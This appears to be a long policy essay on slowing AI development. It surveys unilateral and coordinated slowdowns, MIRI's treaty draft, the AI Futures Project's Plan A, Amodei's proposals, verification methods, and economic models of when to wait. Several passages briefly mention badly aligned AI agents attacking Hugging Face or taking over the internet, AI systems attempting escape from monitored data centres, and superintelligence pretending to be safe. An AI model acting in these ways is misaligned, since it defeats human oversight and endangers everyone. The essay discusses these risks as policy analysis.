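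A lead in AI could make even the leading country less safe, for example by weakening nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter one another partly because each could retaliate after an attack. AI might help a country find its enemy's submarines and missiles, or the enemy might merely believe that it could. A government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack would have reason to keep them ready to launch, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. A race would leave governments less time to negotiate ways to reduce these risks.

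Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would bring dominance. A country whose AI was many steps ahead might be able to overpower a rival, but a slightly better AI might not be enough. If they are right, a leader could slow down for a while without a rival gaining dominance.

All this weakens the case for racing more than it strengthens the case for stopping alone. If the rival raced and won, most of the same risks would remain, and the country that had stopped would have less say over them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race when its rival is certain to race whatever the country does. They think this certainty is unrealistic.

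### Expecting others to race

A country that assumes its rivals will race can push them into racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speeding up gives rivals reason to fear domination and to conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. They also cite a review that found no public evidence that China was racing to AGI.

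That evidence is dated, and the American government now talks openly about winning. But the argument about expectations can hold even if someone is already racing. Carlsmith makes it too, warning that people who treat a rival's defection as obvious may bring it about. He adds, however, that a government that does not believe in the risk of losing control of AI may race whatever anyone else does.

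Some Chinese commentators have the same suspicion about Americans. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying of AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." It also quotes Li Yong, a trade researcher, who called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. A state newspaper chose these experts, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese developers or officials privately think.

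They had some evidence for this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September, he also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China. Such controls could help an American company slow down without losing its lead, but they also make the slowdown look like a plan to hold China back. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, and Anthropic's pause in releases two months later is only a partial exception.

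If American developers carry on because they expect Chinese developers to, and Chinese developers do the same, each side helps make its own prediction come true. One side could change this by slowing down alone, but only if the other notices, believes the slowdown is real and would rather slow down too.

### Resilience instead of restraint

Someone who thinks slowing down alone is futile could instead work on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform.

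Resilience does not depend on what rivals agree to do. An email filter can block a fraudulent message, and a bank can restore its records from a backup, no matter where the AI behind the attack was built. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that keeping powerful models in a few hands is a brittle defence. Restricting access gets harder as the cost of building models falls, and a society that has relied on it may be badly exposed when it fails.

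Anthropic plans some work of this kind for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons. It intends to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to one early.

Resilience is a weaker answer to loss of control. A hospital can recover once a criminal's attack is over, but a hostile superintelligence might never stop attacking. Kapoor and colleagues rely so heavily on resilience partly because they expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. Someone who expects AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027 has less reason to think there will be time to prepare.

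Resilience also takes time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws need debate and institutions adapt slowly, however good the models are. People who want a more resilient society therefore have a reason to want slower AI too, but slowing down alone would not hold back attackers elsewhere.

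## The case for slowing down only together with rivals

Many people who think companies are building AI too fast see little point in one country stopping. They want everyone who could build superintelligence to slow down together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett et al. of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers think learning to build superintelligence safely could take decades, so neither delay would be long enough.

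Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes a similar comparison in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

This argument depends on how long the safety work will take. If one more year were enough, a leading country could use its lead to do the work and would not need an agreement. If the work takes ten years, no country has a long enough lead. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and people who expect the work to be hard tend to want the widest agreements.

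Rivals also have to trust each other. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, in which each side would gladly cooperate, but only if it expects the other to. Proposals for a joint slowdown therefore cover at length how countries would check on one another.

### A halt that could last decades

MIRI's draft agreement would stop general AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using the AI they already have. The United States and China would lead a coalition, try to bring in every other country, and form the first executive council. Other countries with power over AI development could join the council later.

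The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's 10²⁷ and is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be the worse mistake.

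Members would then have to find the world's AI chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and spies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one small hidden cluster could not quickly break the ceiling. Several linked clusters could do it faster, so an earlier MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, forbids owners from networking small clusters. It also gives countries 120 days to move larger clusters to declared sites.

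Limiting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer. So the agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Work on narrow tools such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop progress.

The coalition would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that stayed out, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. To justify such measures, the earlier draft compares one superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Enforcement like this would make the whole world a slow zone for frontier development, whether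 or not every country had agreed to it.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had years of proven success and experts agreed that their methods worked. They accept that the halt would deprive people of useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' lead. They think a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% could reasonably prefer a shorter or looser agreement.

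They also say that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with less demanding steps that build confidence and transparency, and working up to the full agreement.

### Superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project published a less severe plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group calls the deal "Plan A" and says this is a recommendation, not a prediction.

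Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in which the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips. They would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country could send auditors to see what the other was doing. Alexander contributed some of the plan's writing but is not one of its listed authors.

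Companies would keep training and selling AI inside these data centres. The models' capabilities could not exceed a ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, once AI matched the best human experts. For the next several years, huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems and people watched for attempts to escape. Countries would move on to superintelligence only when they were confident they could make it safe.

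Plan A assumes that any deal will eventually break down, so it does not try to hold AI back for longer. Alexander points out that Russia and the United States kept up their nuclear arms treaties for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might also miss 1.5% of chips, and the project calculates that a government secretly using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within ten or twenty years.

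MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about what to do with that time. Plan A relies on very capable AI to solve most of the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues call this kind of plan an "irresponsible gamble", because AI systems may be too dangerous to use by the time they are capable enough to solve the problem. The AI Futures Project takes the objection seriously enough to include a longer halt, based on MIRI's, among its alternatives.

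Plan A also reverses the usual idea of a slow zone. Countries would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them could monitor, and the rest of the world would be the slow zone. Plan A proposes this because it predicts that AI will make economies grow so fast that the growth itself could start an arms race or help someone build a terrible weapon.

The scenario assumes that an American president will propose the deal. Alexander says the writers let America act wisely but made every other country act in its own interest. So the scenario tests whether the plan could work once the United States wanted it, but gives little evidence about whether the United States ever will. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen (*First look*, 2026).

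### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for much less in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training or technical progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, if as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

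Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them without its rivals. It would give outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, much the same access as its employees have. They would check that the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step would let rivals check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though it would not slow anything down by itself.

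In the next step, the other frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says this agreement would require government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the last step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can. The steps need not happen in that order.

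Amodei wants to do all this without giving up America's lead. MIRI would sacrifice the lead, and Plan A would let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Amodei's plan would therefore win support in Washington more easily, but it offers Beijing less.

### From September to December 2026

The leading companies were already talking about slowing down before Amodei's essay. Axios reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its own model training. He also said OpenAI might have to pace development so that society could adapt. Some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

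Support for the essay came quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI.

In Washington, Johnson and Bessent were less enthusiastic. They wanted to leave any slowdown to the companies, but the companies could not arrange one among themselves without legal risk. Felstead (2026) had warned in Lawfare in June that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, might prevent a coordinated pause. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to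 an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to want the government's permission before they slow down together.

The US and Chinese governments made some progress towards working together on AI. It was at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.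 A hotline could help each government recognise that an incident was an accident, but it would not limit what either country builds.

In this second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress write some of his ideas into law. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily and delay one large training run by six weeks.

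The AI Futures Project modelled how long these measures would delay AI development. Lifland reports that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to one training run would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland suspects that the last figure is a little too low. They still suggest that a measure can slow AI development much less than it appears to.

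OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

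Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became much better at acting in the world.

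Companies can't keep to a shared limit unless they agree on how to measure it, and no single test captures everything a model can do. The arithmetic operations that MIRI's limit covers are easier to count, but their number is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### Who should move first

Amodei does not want the United States to stop. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down alone "absolutely correct".

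Lifland also wants an agreement with China, but his advice for now is nearly the opposite. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies start again, as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad, and predicts that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

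People who want to slow down together can still disagree about whether one side should pause first. A short American pause would be more convincing than speeches because the US would be giving something up. But it would use up part of a lead that may be only a few months long, and China might just wait for the Americans to start again.

Chinese reactions are harder to judge. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai gives a fair account of Anthropic's case for a conditional pause, including the point that an effective pause would need both the United States and China. But it also treats Anthropic's talk of safety as a "narrative" that the company built as part of its long-term positioning. The experts in the Global Times had similar suspicions. Neither source shows what agreement the Chinese government would sign.

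Alexander argues that China might agree to Plan A because its leaders may share American fears about losing control, and because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The second reason holds only if the deal produces a tie, which the chip export controls that Amodei wants would make less likely. China has most reason to accept a deal in which the United States gives up its lead.

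### Checking for hidden research

Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many on-site inspections each would accept in a year. The two countries never agreed on a number, and their treaty that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal because they were much harder to detect from abroad.

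Large training runs are hard to hide, like the tests that the treaty banned. Research on better algorithms is easier to hide, as underground tests were, because a few people can do much of the thinking in an ordinary office.

The tools for even the easier half are not ready. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is developing technology to verify a slowdown, and Alexander expects the tools for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a LessWrong writer who signs as David and says he is not an expert concludes that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Inspectors and satellites could check that they stayed off, and better tools would let countries turn them back on for permitted work.

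Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest checking how companies divide their computing power. A company would log every job its chips ran, and auditors would work out how much of the computing power went to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and the company uses much of the rest to serve customers. They concede that basic logs would make it too easy to cheat, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

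Inspecting chip clusters would not reveal that someone had devised a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given capability to a third of the previous year's level. If that continued, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink from 16 chips to about half a chip in three years. MIRI therefore wants to ban research into such algorithms as well as limit chips.

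Supporters of the ban reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and use spies. Inspectors would also allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules. These measures would probably slow research greatly, because few scientists would build a career on work they could never publish. But the measures would be much less likely to catch a determined government with a small secret team. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the agreement would not survive the discovery of a completely different kind of AI that needed little computing power.

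Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes AI research public. On LessWrong, where the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one commenter objected that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict what researchers could share, with Chinese officials inside American labs and American officials inside Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that under this arrangement both governments would learn about any such breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing.

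One of the plan's authors answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, though less drastically. Another participant estimated that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, controlling the chips would hold back most of the research too. But this is only one person's figure, and a great deal depends on it.

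### Keeping secrets from an inspector

A body that approves training runs has to know what developers plan. Under MIRI's earlier draft, a country would report every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it started and hand over all the training code. Staff of an international agency could examine the data under supervision. Some would presumably come from rival countries and might pass what they learned to companies or intelligence services at home. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

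To limit the damage, the draft would have the agency record who looked at sensitive data, protect that data from copying, and keep the details of a declared run confidential unless it found a violation. Those rules would make it harder to steal a dataset, but an inspector could still remember a good idea. A secret training method would be worth less under a real halt, because nobody could legally use it to build a frontier model, but it would become valuable again if the agreement collapsed.

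Plan A deals with leaks by leaving less to steal. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the trained parameters that anyone would need to run the model. Outsiders could then check a company's work, and no government could gain much by planting a spy among the inspectors. But a company could no longer profit from methods its competitors didn't know, so the leading firms would have strong reasons to resist.

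As a compromise, Amodei's evaluators would see a company's secrets without publishing them or showing them to its rivals, much like the regulator in Carlsmith's domestic model. This could work among American companies that trust the same evaluator. But the Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American organisation's word that American labs had slowed down, and would probably want its own people to check.

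### Who would hold the power

Rules strong enough to stop superintelligence would give somebody a great deal of power, and some of Amodei's critics think Anthropic would get it. Berkowitz reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

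A company can believe in a slowdown and also profit from one, because limits that kept competitors in their current positions would help whoever was ahead. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let an independent regulator set the limits, and Amodei does ask for legislation, but it isn't evidence about whether the risks are real.

The worry with an international agreement is the power it would give governments. MIRI's plan would gather AI chips in fewer places, monitor training and keep track of researchers. In the earlier draft, the head of the new agency could immediately tighten the limits on training or research for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, after which the executive council would have to approve the change. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The later version starts with only the United States and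 China. This would make decisions faster, but nearly every other country would live under rules that two governments could change.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. An agreement would at least give countries time to set up better institutions, and they suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency to prevent abuse. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument about the present race, and its own plan would spread power by letting dozens of companies reach the frontier.

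*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a more practical answer to the fear that governments would end up watching everyone's computer. It points out that a single H100 chip costs about $40,000, so phones and ordinary laptops don't contain one. Combining many weaker chips works badly, and the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. This is reassuring about privacy as long as dangerous AI needs expensive chips, but it doesn't settle who would control the chips that governments did regulate.

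Plan A explains in detail how the two governments would see what each other's chips were doing, but not how they would settle a disagreement about what to do next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness but objects that it has no actual decision procedures. Alexander writes that other countries would be observers without a real vote, and would get access to AI and a share of the wealth in return. Around 2040, aligned AI systems would take final control of nuclear weapons so that no human leader could misuse them.

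MIRI's reply about power is strongest if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If superintelligence is far away, an agreement could give two governments new powers over research and computing long before anyone needed protection from it. Governments rarely give up such powers quickly, and MIRI's terms would let these two keep them until experts agreed that the danger had passed.

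## What uncertainty about the outcome implies about waiting

Rivals complicate every argument about slow zones, so we start with a case that has none. Suppose one authority could decide for the whole world when to build superintelligence, but didn't know whether the result would be wonderful or disastrous.

Uncertainty about the outcome is not by itself a reason to wait. Someone who can't predict a coin toss gains nothing by tossing the coin tomorrow. Waiting becomes valuable when one of the choices is permanent and better information is coming. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping such a choice open.

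### A forest that nobody can put back

Two papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, introduced the idea. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government can either keep or clear for farming. A government that keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't get the forest back after clearing it.

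In the OECD's example, keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something precious, such as valuable genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 190 on average, so a government that had to make a final decision today would clear it. But a government that waits can keep a precious forest (320) and clear an ordinary one (140). Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average, and the option value is the 30 gained over clearing the forest at once.

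The government doesn't have to be especially cautious to prefer waiting, because this calculation uses only averages. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that people who ignore the chance of learning more understate the advantage of waiting. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action can still be the right one. For example, if clearing the forest immediately were worth 250, the government should clear it.

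Like clearing a forest, building superintelligence can be put off until next year, but it may be impossible to undo if people lose control of it. But option value may not be the largest part of the problem. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. How people value what they might gain or lose also matters a lot for superintelligence.

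### When waiting gains nothing

The OECD chapter notes that delay is pointless if nothing can resolve the ignorance. If nobody could ever tell a safe superintelligence from one pretending to be safe, the authority would face the same risk after waiting ten years, unless researchers had found a safer way to build the system.

People may also have to go ahead in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. If development is the only source of information, the case for some development gets stronger. But a company can drill a few exploratory wells without building a whole oilfield, and biologists can look for medicinal plants without clearing any forest. So the case for going ahead depends on how much development it takes to learn something useful.

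Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD's example is climate policy, where a government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but also can't easily reverse the warming if it delays. With AI, the permanent harm from waiting falls on those of the roughly 60 million people who die each year whom it could have helped cure had it arrived sooner.

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Calling superintelligence irreversible therefore doesn't settle whether to wait. Deciding requires comparing the permanent harm from building it too soon with the permanent harm from building it late.

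### Adopting AI slowly while learning about it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), makes a comparison of this kind for the use of AI. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted the new technology can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy in the model is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and to add others as confidence in its safety grows.

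In one example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce that chance to about 8%, and 40 years would reduce it to about 3%. In the same example, half the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back, and damages would range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

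In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. One is the assumption that a disaster does more harm when the technology is more capable. The other is that fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption, though it should still be gradual.

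In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on AI use would slow adoption in every sector without changing which sectors go first. Setting a separate tax for each sector could change that, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one.

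A simpler rule would let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and ban it from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looked unlikely enough. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "regulatory sandbox" and prove that, in their model, some version of it is always better than leaving companies alone. The low-risk sectors are inside the sandbox, and the sectors outside it are slow zones.

This is good support for making hospitals or power stations wait while other businesses experiment, but the model has limits. It assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn something from early use, which would be a reason to try AI in a few places first. The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate while sectors wait, so it can't show whether anyone should slow its development.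 Finally, the model works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect much faster growth than that.

A business can have its own reasons to delay full deployment of AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a small trial or wait. If the company expects much better AI soon, waiting or running a trial can become more attractive than full deployment, even though AI overall has become more valuable. But a company that would learn a lot from using AI in its daily work may still do better to deploy it at once.

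Regulators don't always need to make anyone wait. The economist Joshua Gans argues that when people discover harms only gradually, making companies pay for them afterwards often works better than restricting the technology in advance. That could work for a biased hiring tool, because its maker can compensate the people it rejected. But compensation is no use against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or does more damage than any company could pay for.

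### What another year has to achieve

The same reasoning gives a simple test for delaying superintelligence itself. Let r be the chance that building it now causes a catastrophe, and d be how much that chance falls if everyone waits a year. Let b be the yearly background loss, such as deaths from disease, that safe superintelligence would end.

Count a safe superintelligence as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Building it now is worth 1 − r on average. Waiting a year is worth (1 − b)(1 − r + d), because the world has to get through the year before it faces the smaller risk. Waiting is therefore better if

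(1 − b)(1 − r + d) > 1 − r

which simplifies to

d > b(1 − r) / (1 − b).

Binder (2021) had reached much the same rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent.

Carlsmith suggests two values for b. The first is the share of the world's population that dies each year, about 0.75%. With r at 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile by this measure if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to 19.4%. The second value is for someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and it counts only threats that could end it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts these at roughly 0.1% a year, rounding up an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. With this value, the risk from AI has to fall by only about 0.08 percentage points.

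Carlsmith thinks safety research could quite easily meet these low thresholds for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. He may well be right, but nobody has measured d. Expert estimates of r differ by tens of percentage points, so no survey could detect whether a year of research had reduced the risk by 0.6 percentage points.

Waiting is much harder to justify when the risk is already small. If r is 1% and b is 0.75%, one year of research would have to remove about three-quarters of the remaining risk. Carlsmith criticises people who talk as though a pause would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, however slowly safety research was going.

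The test also treats b as fixed. Existing AI could make the world more dangerous during the wait, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, and delay would then do more harm if superintelligence could have prevented this. Delay would do less harm if medicine improved, or if a safe superintelligence left many of the old dangers in place. If superintelligence removed only half of the background loss, the test's threshold would fall by half.

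### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about the subject, now argues that long delays would be bad for most people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but will certainly die without an operation. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

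Bostrom assumes people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it at once would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that chance would have to be below 33%.

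The 97% figure applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom's answers about timing depend more on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, launching immediately is best under his basic formula, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best delay is about eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about two and a half years if it falls by half each year. If it falls by 90% a year, the best delay is only about 15 months, because most of the risk is soon gone.

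Higher starting risks justify longer delays. The best delay is also somewhat longer if people value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries. But in most of Bostrom's examples, it is still less than ten years.

The best date to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. A healthy 25-year-old has time to wait for better odds, but someone with terminal cancer does not. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gave them priority would involve shorter delays. Supporters of slow zones can easily overlook these people, who most need what the zones are delaying.

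### What future generations change

Bostrom counts only people now alive, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission" when the danger is to humanity's whole future. If a year's delay means a cure comes too late for 60 million people, that is a terrible loss, but later generations can still use the cure. There will be no later generations if superintelligence kills everyone. Carlsmith therefore thinks a wise world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer.

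He also thinks Bostrom overestimates how many people would die during the wait. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a 2.5% risk of death each year, more than three times the actual death rate. The figures differ mainly because Bostrom assumes everyone has the same risk every year, whereas most people have a low risk for decades and a high one in old age. For a delay of a few years, the actual death rate is the better guide.

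The choice of b makes a large difference. The table applies the one-year test repeatedly to a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Yearly loss that superintelligence would end | Fall in risk needed to justify the first year | Years worth waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 2.1 points | 0 |
| 0.75% (actual death rate) | 0.6 points | 10 |
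| 0.1% (other threats to civilisation) | 0.08 points | 29 |

Safety research makes the same progress in every row. People who agreed completely about the technology could still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

Bostrom says in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to consider humanity's survival too, but left it out because the paper was already so long. He told a critic in the LessWrong discussion that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

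Attitudes to risk also matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much risk of extinction a government should accept for faster growth. The answer depends on how much people gain from getting richer when they are already rich. If each doubling of income improves their lives less than the one before, the government should accept very little risk, however fast AI would make the economy grow. If each doubling is worth at least as much as the last, it should accept much more. This is partly a question about what people want, so more research on AI can't settle it.

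### Whether a slowdown also slows safety research

The test assumes that safety research continues during the wait. Some of that research may need more capable models than anyone has built. Slowing AI development could then lower d, because researchers would have more time but less to study. The same problem arises in Fisher and Hanemann's oil well example.

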